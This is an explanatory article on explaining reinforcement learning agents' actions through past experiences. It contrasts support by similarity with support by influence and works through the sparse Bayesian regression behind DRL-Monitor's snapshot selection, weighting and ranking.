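# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's action by the past experiences that support it

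## The agent, its past experience and two meanings of "support"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots and train language models. A trained agent chooses actions without giving reasons, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply them. One approach in that field, example-based explanation, explains an action by presenting past situations from the agent's own experience that support it. "Support" can mean that the agent took the same action in a similar past situation, or that it acts as it does now because of what it learned in that situation. Evidence for the first claim is at best weak evidence for the second.

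### States, actions and values

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment; a robot's state might include its position and a camera image. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates the immediate result. The *return* is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. An *experience*, or *record*, is the stored state, action, reward and new state from one step.

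Many agents work by estimating a *Q-value*, written $Q(s,a)$: the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is then simply to take the action with the highest Q-value. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this kind:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

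Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that followed, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The term in brackets is the error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had predicted. If the prediction was exactly right, the error is zero and the Q-value does not change. An agent can therefore store a record of an experience without learning anything from it.

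In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, single out two algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) takes a state and outputs a Q-value for every action at once. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of actions with a positive *advantage*, meaning actions that do better than the policy's average in that state, and limits how much one round of training can change the policy. Both networks turn the raw state into a list of numbers, called the *latent representation*, before producing their outputs. Two camera images that differ in nearly every pixel can have similar latent representations if the network has learned to treat them alike.

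### What happens to the records

DQN keeps its records in a *replay buffer*. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a first-in-first-out store, from which the network trains on samples of old experience rather than only the latest run. A well-known variant samples records with large errors more often.

PPO has a *rollout buffer*, where a rollout is one recorded run of the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares it with a replay buffer, which holds millions of steps and serves many updates. A rollout buffer holds one batch, which the training program typically goes through three to ten times and then deletes. The data are deleted because PPO limits policy change by comparing the new policy with the one that gathered the data, and that comparison is no longer meaningful once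 the data are old.

Some language-model training keeps even less experience. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm compares their rewards. As Yoo and colleagues note, the algorithm uses each answer for one update and then discards it. Their own method reuses answers, but the policy changes so quickly that the best-performing version discarded any answer more than ten training steps old.

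Explaining an action by its history therefore requires a saved record of that history. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the answers a small language model wrote over 1,000 training steps. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate those answers, right and wrong alike, without rewards. Replaying the archive in order reproduced the original learning curve with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Training on the last batch alone, a thousandth of the archive, recovered nearly all of the final performance. On a set of logic puzzles, it cut the gap to the fully trained model from 71.9 points to 0.9. An archive can thus hold most of what training achieved, but the records that are enough to rebuild a behaviour may not be enough to explain it, because other records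 may have given rise to it. Here, the last batch was enough only because 999 earlier updates had brought the model to the point of writing such answers.

### Why a policy does not lead back to its experiences

Even if all the records survive, the policy holds no pointer to them. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that receives a negative reward near a staircase and so learns to take another route. Someone who later asks why the robot took the longer route will find in the policy only that one number is lower than another.

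The rewards that produced a Q-value cannot be recovered from the value alone. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the Q-value starts at 0 and the action ends the run, so the update does not include a next state. Rewards of 8 and then 0 move the Q-value to 4 and then to 2. Rewards of 0 and then 4 leave it at 0 and then move it to 2, so both histories end at the same value. A neural network makes it even harder to trace a Q-value back to particular experiences, because each record adjusts parameters that the network uses for every state.

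Most explanations of single actions do not refer to the agent's past experience. In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 54 that explain an action by features of the current input and 31 that explain it by expected outcomes, ten of those by reward. For the robot, a feature explanation might be a heat map over the camera picture, highlighting the staircase. A reward explanation might split the Q-value into one part for reaching the goal and another for falling. Alabdulkarim and colleagues explain actions by reward, with a separate model for each source of reward. (They call these models "influence predictors", but they mean the influence of a reward source, not of a past record.) Either kind of explanation may be what a user needs, but neither identifies an occasion on which the robot learned to keep away from the staircase. Few papers try to identify such occasions, and surveys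 classify them differently. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) list two under "identify training points" in a sample of 49. Saulières puts the work on *snapshots*, past states kept as examples, under summaries of the whole policy, and Cheng and colleagues have a "dataset-level" heading.

### Keeping, weighting and ranking

An example-based method works in three steps. First, it stores a set of items, and only these can appear in an explanation. Second, it gives each item a weight for how much the item matters in general. Third, it ranks the items for the specific decision being explained.

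Nearest-neighbour retrieval is a common method in the survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. Its first two steps are nearly trivial, since it keeps the whole training set and weights every item equally. It then ranks the items by distance to the current case, so searching a large set naively is slow, and the nearest case may not be near where the stored data are thin. Snapshot recorders instead select a few states during training and store each with a weight. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, keep the records of one rollout buffer and compute a fresh score for each against the action under study.

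It matters whether the evidence comes from weighting or ranking, because a large overall weight does not make a state relevant to this particular action, and ranking by closeness does not show whether the agent learned from the state. If the robot's fall was never stored, neither step can recover it.

### Support by similarity and support by influence

A past state gives *support by similarity* to an action when it resembles the current state and its action or value agrees. Let $z(s)$ be the latent representation of state $s$, and let $k$ be a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, here from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, a past state $s_i$ with action $a_i$ supports action $a$ in state $s$ to the degree $k(z(s), z(s_i))$ if $a_i = a$.

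Distance between raw inputs reveals something about the data but little about the model, so many methods measure distance in the model's latent representation, as Poché and colleagues explain. Even then, a person may misread why two inputs match. If both show red, round objects, a viewer may credit the colour when the network responded to the shape. A close match in the latent space also does not establish that the past example influenced the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of retrieval for a language model under the heading "Similarity not causation" and makes no claim about training influence.

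*Support by influence* is a claim about an alternative history: the agent would favour the action less had it not learned from the experience. Making the claim exact requires a quantity to watch. Hu and colleagues use the log-probability of the action, $f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. For any such $f$, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the effect of leaving out a record $z$ as

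$$f(\tilde\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ holds the final parameters and $\tilde\theta_{-z}$ those that training would have reached without $z$. If $f$ is the log-probability of the action, a negative result means that the record supports the action. Strictly, Liu and colleagues remove one use of the record in one training batch, since the same record can serve several updates. Their definition also lets the removal run its full course: the parameters change, and the changed policy then gathers different data.

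### A robot beside the stairs

A small example shows how the two meanings differ. A robot starts at a doorway. It can take a detour, which ends the run with a reward of 6, or the short way, which gives no reward and leads to a landing beside a staircase. From the landing it can only go on, and it either arrives and receives 10 or falls and receives −30. The robot has a table of Q-values and a replay buffer, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. It has not yet fallen. It has learned a value of 6 for the detour, 10 for the short way and 10 for going on from the landing, so it takes the short way.

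Then it falls. The error is −30 − 10 = −40, and the value of going on from the landing drops to 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −10. The values at the doorway have not changed yet. Next the training program draws an older record from the replay buffer, a step from the doorway onto the landing. The error was zero when the robot made that step, but now it is 0 + (−10) − 10 = −20. The value of the short way drops from 10 to 0, which is below the detour's 6. On its next run the robot takes the detour and receives the 6 that the table predicted, so the values don't change.

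The robot is now back at the doorway and picks the detour again. A table of Q-values has no latent representation, so this example uses position instead, with the kernel $e^{-d^2}$ for two positions $d$ metres apart. The robot stands 0.2 metres from where it began its last detour, 0.3 metres from where it began the older step, and 3 metres from where the fall happened. The last two columns assume that the training program does not replace the missing record with anything.

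| Record | Similarity to current state | Error at last use | Value of short way without the record | Choice without the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last detour | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | detour |
| Older step onto the landing | 0.91 | −20 | 10 | short way |
| Fall | below 0.001 | −40 | 10 | short way |

Ranking past experiences by similarity puts the last detour first, even though the robot would act the same without it. The fall ranks last, but removing it makes the robot take the short way. Removing the older step also changes the choice, although that step had zero reward and the opposite action to the current one, because the update on it passed the loss from the landing back to the doorway.

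Even in a case this small, the influence of two records together is not the sum of their separate influences. Leaving out either the fall or the older step raises the value of the short way by 10, and leaving out both also raises it by only 10. The calculation also holds every other record fixed. A robot that went on gathering data without having learned from the fall would keep using the short way, and might well fall on another day.

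An experience can be both similar to the current situation and influential on the agent's choice. The early detours that taught the robot the value of 6 began at the same doorway and also shaped its choice. How often similarity and influence differ in real systems is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from language models. Pezeshkpour and Wallace (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, found that simple retrieval by similarity selects different training examples than gradient-based influence methods do. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, tested several methods in two ways on the language model GPT2-small. One test measured how well a method's scores predict the outcome of retraining on part of the data, and the other measured how a further training step on the method's top-ranked examples affects the model. Methods that did well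 on one test tended to do well on the other, and retrieval by similar representations was the largest exception. Li and colleagues suspect that similarity does not find the examples that would change the parameters most.

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with a reinforcement learning agent that learned to slow down behind another vehicle in a driving simulation. They estimated each record's influence on that action within its own round of training. Early on, the top records were ones in which slowing down had a positive advantage, or some other action a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. In the middle of training, the top records clustered around states like the target, with a vehicle close in front. Near convergence, most influence scores shrank towards zero and were dominated by noise. In that experiment, then, similarity between states was a fair guide to influence in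 the middle of training but a poor one before and after. This is a problem for retrieval by similarity, because late records come from a policy close to the final one and so may match the current state best. Like the robot's last detour, they may still have taught the agent almost nothing.

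## How sparse Bayesian regression selects and weights past states

One line of work uses a regression to choose which states a snapshot recorder stores during training. The regression reconstructs the agent's Q-values from similarities to past states, using as few of those states as possible. The states it retains become the snapshots, and each state's coefficient is its snapshot weight. A snapshot therefore helped to describe the agent's values at some point in training, but the agent did not necessarily learn much from it.

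### From a regression tool to a snapshot recorder

The regression method comes from outside reinforcement learning. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, described a way to predict a number for a new input by comparing it with a small subset of the training examples, called relevance vectors. The support vector machine, then the leading method of this type, usually needed a much larger subset. On a smooth test curve sampled at 100 points without noise, the support vector machine kept 36 points, while the relevance vector machine kept 9 and had a smaller maximum error. The number kept varies with the problem, and on two benchmarks with 240 training examples each, the relevance vector machine kept about 7 and about 59 on average.

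Tipping's original algorithm started with every example in the model and pruned from there, so its computing time grew with the cube of the number of examples. In *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models*, Tipping and Faul (2003) replaced it with an algorithm that adds and deletes examples one at a time. In his lecture slides *Bayesian Inference*, Tipping reports that a regression on 1,000 examples took more than four minutes with the old algorithm and about 14 seconds with the new one. Speed matters for a recorder because it has to repeat the regression throughout training.

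Researchers first used the method in reinforcement learning to help agents learn, and explanation was at most a side benefit. *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning framework Using Relevant Vector Machines* used it to estimate values in control tasks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Vector Machines*, Lee and Anderson built an agent whose Q-values came entirely from such a regression. In one task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent collected 1,000 steps at a time, fitted the regression to Q-learning targets, and carried the relevance vectors over into the next batch. This was meant to prevent forgetting, since a network trained on a run of one-sided data can lose what it learned before.

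Lee (2017) developed this approach in a doctoral dissertation, *Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, and called the retained examples "snapshot memory". Lee also mentioned that people could review the snapshots to "analyze the critical causes" of a solution. This claim is stronger than the method supports, because a state can be useful to a regression without having caused anything.

Lee's agents depended on hand-designed descriptions of the state, which limited their practical use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* (Dao, Mishra and Lee, 2018) removed that limit with a system called DRL-Monitor. A deep network learns the task from raw images, and a sparse Bayesian regression runs beside it and records snapshots. The network chooses the actions and the regression only approximates its Q-values, whereas Lee and Anderson's agent acted on the regression's output.

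### The model and its weights

Take $N$ state–action pairs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and stack the agent's Q-values for them in a vector $\mathbf{Q}$. Each candidate snapshot $x_i$ contributes a list of its similarities to all $N$ pairs, called a basis vector:

$$\phi_i = \big(k(x_1,x_i),\; k(x_2,x_i),\; \dots,\; k(x_N,x_i)\big)^\top$$

These vectors form the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. The regression rebuilds the Q-values as a weighted sum of the columns and treats whatever is left over as Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

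$$\hat{\mathbf{Q}} = \Phi\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{Q} = \hat{\mathbf{Q}} + \varepsilon$$

For a new pair $x$, the prediction is the sum of $w_i\,k(x,x_i)$ over the snapshots $x_i$. A snapshot affects the prediction only to the extent that the new pair resembles it.

If every pair in the batch is a candidate, there are as many weights as Q-values, and an unrestricted fit could use all of them. Tipping's remedy is to give each weight its own prior distribution, a Gaussian with mean zero and precision $\alpha_i$. Precision is the inverse of variance (and this $\alpha_i$ has nothing to do with the learning rate $\alpha$ of Q-learning). A small $\alpha_i$ leaves the weight free to take almost any value, while an infinite one forces it to be exactly zero. Once the precisions are fixed, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian distribution over the weights with covariance $\Sigma$ and mean $\mu$:

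$$\Sigma = (A + \sigma^{-2}\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^{-2}\,\Sigma\,\Phi^\top\mathbf{Q}, \qquad A = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots)$$

The snapshot weight is the mean $\mu_i$, and its variance is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. These are Tipping's formulas. Lee and Anderson, and later Dao and colleagues, write $\alpha I$ in place of the diagonal matrix, which looks like a single precision shared by all the weights, but the selection of states depends on each weight having its own precision.

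A network always gives the same Q-value for the same input, so targets that come from a network contain no measurement noise. The noise term $\sigma^2$ instead stands for the approximation error and works as a tolerance, as Tipping explains in the lecture. One of the lecture's examples approximates a curve with 7 out of 100 basis functions when $\sigma$ is 0.1, and with 15 when $\sigma$ is 0.001. The number of snapshots therefore depends partly on how closely the regression has to follow the network, and the agent's history doesn't contain a fixed number of "important moments". Dao and colleagues start $\sigma^2$ at a tenth of the variance of the Q-values and let the algorithm re-estimate it.

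### The test for keeping a state

The precisions also come from the data. For any set of precisions, one can average over all the weights that the prior allows and work out how probable the actual Q-values are. The result is the *marginal likelihood*, and the algorithm looks for the precisions that make it largest. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{Q}\mid\alpha,\sigma^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[N\log 2\pi + \log|C| + \mathbf{Q}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{Q}\right], \qquad C = \sigma^2 I + \Phi A^{-1}\Phi^\top$$

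Adding a state to the model enlarges $C$, so the model spreads its probability over more sets of Q-values, most of which did not occur. If the state's similarities align with the Q-values that did occur, the improvement in the last term outweighs the loss from this spreading.

Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed how to settle this for one state at a time. They split the matrix into $C = C_{-i} + \alpha_i^{-1}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, where $C_{-i}$ is what remains without candidate $i$. Everything that $\alpha_i$ contributes to the log marginal likelihood then fits into one expression:

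$$\ell(\alpha_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\alpha_i - \log(\alpha_i + s_i) + \frac{q_i^2}{\alpha_i + s_i}\right], \qquad s_i = \phi_i^\top C_{-i}^{-1}\phi_i, \qquad q_i = \phi_i^\top C_{-i}^{-1}\mathbf{Q}$$

The *sparsity factor* $s_i$ (here a number, not a state) is small when the states already in the model have much the same pattern of similarities as the candidate. The *quality factor* $q_i$ measures how well the candidate's pattern matches the part of the Q-values that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. Setting the derivative of $\ell$ to zero gives

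$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i^2}{q_i^2 - s_i}$$

A precision must be positive, so this solution exists only if $q_i^2 > s_i$, in which case the model keeps the state. Otherwise $\ell$ keeps rising as $\alpha_i$ grows, so the best precision is infinite, the weight is zero and the state drops out of the model.

For a state that stays, the weight has a simple form. With the other precisions held fixed, the mean works out as

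$$\mu_i = \frac{q_i}{\alpha_i + s_i} = \frac{q_i}{s_i} - \frac{1}{q_i}$$

Without its prior, a state would get the weight $q_i/s_i$. The prior moves that weight towards zero by $1/q_i$, and the rule drops the state exactly when this would take the weight to zero or past it.

The algorithm applies the test repeatedly, adding states that pass, re-estimating the precision of those already in the model and deleting those that no longer pass. A deleted state can return later if the rest of the model changes. Faul and Tipping proved that the algorithm ends at a joint maximum over all the precisions, but there may be other maxima, so a different order of updates may produce a different set of states.

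### Two similar states, one snapshot

A small example makes the rule concrete. Three state–action pairs, A, B and C, have Q-values 4, 2 and 0, and the noise variance is 1. The similarities of A to the three pairs are 1 (to itself), 0.5 and 0, so its basis vector is (1, 0.5, 0). The model is empty at first, which makes $C_{-i}$ the identity matrix. Then

$$s = 1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25, \qquad q = 1\times 4 + 0.5\times 2 = 5$$

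Since $q^2 = 25$ is far above 1.25, A stays. Its precision is $1.25^2/(25 - 1.25) = 0.066$ and its weight is $5/1.25 - 1/5 = 3.8$. The rebuilt Q-values are 3.8, 1.9 and 0.

Next comes D, a near-duplicate of A with basis vector (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). To keep the arithmetic short, D is only a candidate, and its own Q-value is not among the targets. With A in the model, the inverse of $C_{-i}$ is $I - 0.76\,\phi_A\phi_A^\top$, and the two factors become

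$$s = 1.07 - 0.76\times 1.15^2 = 0.065, \qquad q = 4.6 - 0.76\times 1.15\times 5 = 0.23$$

Now $q^2$ is 0.053, which is less than 0.065, so the rule drops D. The table also shows two variations, one with D as the only candidate and one with an exact copy of A.

| Candidate | Already in the model | $s$ | $q$ | $q^2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1.25 | 5 | 25 | kept, weight 3.8 |
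| D | A | 0.065 | 0.23 | 0.053 | dropped |
| D | nothing | 1.07 | 4.6 | 21.2 | kept, weight 4.1 |
| Exact copy of A | A | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | dropped |

D is excluded only because A is in the model. By itself, D would have been a good snapshot, and its basis vector points in almost the same direction as the Q-values (the cosine of the angle is 0.994). Tipping makes the general point in a footnote that the vectors that survive are not the ones most closely aligned with the targets. A less well aligned state can be selected ahead of D if it explains something that A does not.

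When A and D are both candidates, the model in this example ends up with A and not D, whichever comes first. If it starts with D, the updates add A and after several rounds delete D, because the Q-values are an exact multiple of A's similarities. When two states are identical, there is no such reason to prefer either. An exact copy of a state already in the model has $q^2 = s$, which is a tie, and the rule for ties keeps the existing state. Tipping discusses this case as a thought experiment, in which two identical basis functions can share the prior variance in any proportion without changing the predictions.

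This is fine for prediction, but it can mislead someone who reads the list of snapshots as a list of the experiences that mattered. A dropped state may have mattered to the agent as much as the similar state that was kept, or more. Suppose the robot from the staircase example had twice stepped from the doorway onto the landing, a few centimetres apart. After the fall, the training program drew only one of those two records from the buffer, and the update on that record changed the robot's choice. A regression fitted to the Q-values afterwards has two nearly identical positions with the same action and the same value, and it may well keep the one that the program never replayed.

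### From a game frame to a candidate snapshot

DRL-Monitor applies this regression to a network while it trains. Dao and colleagues used a Double DQN, a version of DQN in which one copy of the network picks the next action for the training target and a slower-changing copy estimates its value. They expect the monitor to work with other deep reinforcement learning algorithms but tested only this one.

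For each image, the monitor takes the latent representation (the paper's term is "perception") from the layer just before the part of the network that computes Q-values. This is a sensible place to compare states because the remaining layers have no other information about the image, so two images with the same latent representation must get the same Q-values.

Actions need a representation too, because the regression compares state–action pairs. Dao and colleagues assign each action a vector by hand. In the maze, left is $[-1, 0]$, right is $[1, 0]$, up is $[0, 1]$ and down is $[0, -1]$. The similarity of two pairs is the product of a kernel on the latent representations $p$ and a kernel on the action vectors $a$:

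$$k(x, x_i) = k_s(p, p_i) \times k_a(a, a_i)$$

Because the two kernels multiply, a pair scores highly only if its states and its actions are both similar. Take two states with a latent similarity of 0.9, and let the action kernel be $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the action vectors. If the actions are the same, the product is 0.9. For left and up it is 0.12, and for left and right it is 0.016. The hand-made action vectors therefore build into every explanation the assumption that going left is more like going up than like going right. That may be reasonable in a maze, but the network may treat the actions differently.

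The monitor then adds the stored snapshots to the new data and fits the sparse regression to the network's current Q-values. The regression selects from the old and new states together, and the states it keeps are candidates for permanent storage.

### The acceptance filter

A regression that fits badly can still leave survivors, so the monitor checks the fit before it stores anything. It accepts the candidates only if

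$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat{Q}_i - Q_i)^2} \;<\; \tau\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\bar{Q} - Q_i)^2}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average Q-value and $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is a fraction of the error one would make by guessing the average every time. Lee and Anderson had used a fixed limit on the error for the same purpose. A relative limit has the advantage that it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

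The condition is a familiar statistic in disguise. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i(\hat{Q}_i - Q_i)^2}{\sum_i(\bar{Q} - Q_i)^2} \;>\; 1 - \tau^2$$

where $R^2$ is the usual measure of how much of the variation a regression accounts for. Dao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5 in the maze and to 0.1 in the two Atari games, Pong and MsPacman. The filter thus demands an $R^2$ above 0.75 in the maze and above 0.99 in the games. In the example with three pairs, the fit that keeps A has an error ratio of 0.08 and would pass either filter. A fit that keeps only D has a ratio of 0.19. It would pass the maze's filter and fail the one for the games.

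Even an $R^2$ of 0.99 is weak evidence that the snapshots would predict Q-values well for other states, because it is measured on the same batch that the regression fitted. It also pools all states and actions, whereas the agent's choice depends on the differences between actions within one state. Suppose the Q-values in a batch have a standard deviation of 10. The filter then allows a root-mean-square error of just under 1 with $\tau = 0.1$, and just under 5 with $\tau = 0.5$. If the agent prefers left to right by 0.3 in some state, a regression that passes the filter at either setting could easily rank the two actions in the wrong order. Such small gaps are probably common in games where the agent can make up for one poor step at the next.

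The filter also affects which periods of training are recorded. When a batch fails, the monitor stores none of its candidates, however important the experiences in it were. If batches fail more often while the network's values are changing quickly, the record will contain few experiences from the periods when the agent was learning most. Dao and colleagues do not report how often batches failed.

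### Storage, updating and merging

For each accepted snapshot, the method permanently stores the raw image, the action, and the mean and variance of the weight. Keeping the raw image is useful because its latent representation changes as the network trains, and the current network can re-encode an old image for comparison with new ones.

Storage is permanent for the image but not for the weight. If a new fit selects a snapshot that is already in storage, the monitor updates the weight by

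$$w_i \leftarrow (1 - c)\,w_i + c\,w_i^{\text{new}}$$

where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $c$ would make the weight a running average over many fits. Dao and colleagues set $c = 1$ to keep the analysis simple, and the old weight then disappears from the formula altogether. Lee and Anderson, who used the same parameter in their agent, noted that a value of 1 completely ignores earlier models. They chose 1 for the car on the hill and 0.1 for a pole-balancing task. With $c = 1$, a weight in DRL-Monitor reflects only the latest accepted fit that touched the snapshot. It does not add up the state's importance over the whole of training.

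To stop the storage from filling with near-copies, the monitor merges candidates that are very similar to a stored snapshot. When the kernel gives a similarity above 0.99, it discards the new image and adjusts the weight of the closest stored snapshot instead:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1 - c)\,w_i + c\sum_j k(x_j, x_i)\,w_j^{\text{new}}$$

The sum runs over the new candidates $j$ that match stored snapshot $i$. Suppose a stored snapshot has weight 3, and two candidates with weights 2 and −0.5 each match it with similarity 0.995. With $c = 1$, the stored weight becomes $0.995 \times 2 - 0.995 \times 0.5 \approx 1.49$. The displayed image is still the old one, but its weight now comes from two later states that are not stored. A viewer cannot tell from the image when the agent visited those states or how many there were.

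Dao and colleagues call a snapshot *active* if its weight is not close to zero, which means it contributes to the description of the agent. The storage can hold many more snapshots than are active at a given time, as it did in both Atari games.

### What a negative weight means

In their figures, Dao and colleagues draw a snapshot's action as a green arrow if its weight is positive and a red arrow if it is negative. A negative weight means only that, with the other snapshots held fixed, being close to that snapshot lowers the Q-value that the regression predicts. Dao and colleagues read some of the red arrows as actions that the agent has learned to avoid, which is sometimes right but doesn't follow from the negative weight alone.

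A state–action pair with a good Q-value can get a negative weight because of its neighbours. Suppose two pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and Q-values of 10 and 6. The only weights that reproduce both values exactly are 14.4 and −5.6, and the sparse regression approaches them as the noise variance shrinks towards zero. The first pair's snapshot would by itself predict 11.6 for the second pair, and the negative weight corrects this to 6. An observer would be mistaken to conclude from a red arrow here that the agent regarded the action as harmful.

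A weight's sign also depends on where zero lies on the Q-value scale. Before the robot's fall, its Q-values at the doorway were 6 for the detour and 10 for the short way. If the action kernel treats the two actions as unrelated, the weights are close to 6 and 10, both positive, even though the robot always takes the short way. Subtracting 8 from both Q-values doesn't change the robot's choice, but the weights become about −2 and 2. Tipping's regression includes a constant term that could absorb such a shift, but the formula that Dao and colleagues give for DRL-Monitor does not.

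The rule for keeping a state also ignores the sign, since it uses the square of $q_i$. Tipping points out that a basis vector aligned with the negative of the targets can be just as relevant as one aligned with the targets. Comparing the network's Q-values for all the actions in a state is a safer way to tell whether the agent disfavours one of them, and it takes one pass through the network and no snapshots.

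### A surrogate for the network

DRL-Monitor's regression is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people examine in its place. Dao's (2022) dissertation, *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classes the approach as "re-approximation", which it defines as fitting an interpretable model to the original model's inputs and outputs without reading its internals. DRL-Monitor does read one internal layer, which ties it more closely to the network than this definition suggests. But the snapshots and their weights are still part of the regression, and the network does not use them when it acts.

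The regression also does not use information about how the network learned. Its formulas include latent representations, actions and current Q-values, but not the reward at each step, the size of the error or the number of times the training program replayed a record. Two agents that arrived at the same network through different training histories would therefore produce the same regression on the same batch.

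The Bayesian regression attaches a variance to every prediction, but a small variance can mean that no snapshot is relevant to the current state. With one snapshot in the model, as in the earlier example, the variance of a prediction is $1 + 0.76\,k^2$, where $k$ is the similarity of the new pair to A. The variance is 1.76 at A itself and falls to 1 for a pair that does not resemble A at all. Tipping describes this behaviour, in which the error bars shrink to the noise level far from the data, and acknowledges that it may seem odd. The similarities are therefore a better check than the variance on whether the snapshots are a good guide.

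The meaning of a snapshot's weight also depends on whether the agent acts on the regression, as Lee and Anderson's agent did. If such an agent used the example model, deleting A after the fit would cut the value at A from 3.8 to 0, and the agent might act differently. Leaving A out before the fit, as if the agent had never had the experience, would lower the value only to 3.7, because D would take A's place. When DRL-Monitor runs beside a network, either change affects only the surrogate's prediction. The network's own Q-value stays at 4 and it keeps choosing the same action, so support by influence has to be measured on the network itself.

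## How snapshots are ranked for a decision, and what they showed

By the end of training, DRL-Monitor's storage can hold hundreds of snapshots, too many to take in, so Dao and colleagues show three at a time. To describe a stage of training, they pick the three with the largest absolute weights. To explain a single decision, they pick the three active snapshots with the highest kernel similarity to the current game screen. The regression's prediction is the sum of each snapshot's weight times its similarity.

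### Weight, similarity and their product

Take three new snapshots, A, B and C, and a state–action pair whose Q-value the regression has to predict.

| Snapshot | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity | Place by absolute weight | Place by similarity | Place by size of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | −6 | 0.7 | −4.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

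Each ranking puts a different snapshot first. B has the largest weight but is not very similar to the current situation. A is the most similar to the current situation but has the smallest effect on the prediction. C has the largest effect, but it lowers the Q-value, so someone looking for support for the action would have to skip it and start with B.

The products add up to the predicted Q-value, 1.6. A's product, 1.8, is close to this total only because those of B and C nearly cancel, so a user who saw only A might wrongly think it explained the whole prediction.

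There is also a theoretical case for the product. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, wrote down conditions that a score for a training example's contribution to a prediction ought to meet. One is that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. Another is that if one example has no effect on a second, the second has none on the first. They proved that any score meeting their five conditions has the form

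$$\alpha_i\,K(x_i, x)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a weight that belongs to the example alone and $K$ is a kernel. (This $\alpha_i$ plays the part of the snapshot weight, not of the precision.) They call the two factors global and local importance. The approach goes back to *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which split a network's prediction into contributions from its training examples. In these terms, each of DRL-Monitor's rankings displays one factor and leaves out the other.

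The theorem leaves the choice of kernel open. With a kernel on position, the robot's fall contributes almost nothing to its choice at the doorway, whatever the fall's weight. Tsai and colleagues show that gradient-based influence scores fit the same formula with a different kernel, so a score of this form can measure support by similarity or by influence. Their conditions, as written, also require that an example never contribute negatively to its own prediction. That would rule out a snapshot like C, although the theorem is stated for weights of either sign.

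### Why one action and not another

People often want to know why the agent did one thing and not some other thing. For the regression, the answer is a difference between two sums. Let $p$ be the latent representation of the current state, and let $p_i$ and $a_i$ be the latent representation and action of snapshot $i$. For two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b) = \sum_i w_i\,k_s(p,p_i)\,\big[k_a(a,a_i) - k_a(b,a_i)\big]$$

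Dao and colleagues do not compute this difference, but it follows from their product kernel. A snapshot affects the comparison only if its action is closer to one candidate than to the other.

Suppose A, B and C all record the action left, so the similarities in the table are similarities between states. With the action kernel $e^{-d^2}$ and the maze's action vectors, left has a similarity of 0.135 to up and 0.018 to right. A fourth snapshot, D, records the action up and has a weight of 2 and a state similarity of 0.5.

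D records going up, but it still adds 0.14 to the predicted value of left, because the action kernel gives experience of going up a little weight in predicting the value of going left. D adds the same amount to right, so the 1.57 by which left's predicted value exceeds right's comes entirely from A, B and C. A, B and C contribute 1.38 more to left than to up, and D contributes 0.86 more to up than to left, so left's predicted value is 0.52 higher than up's.

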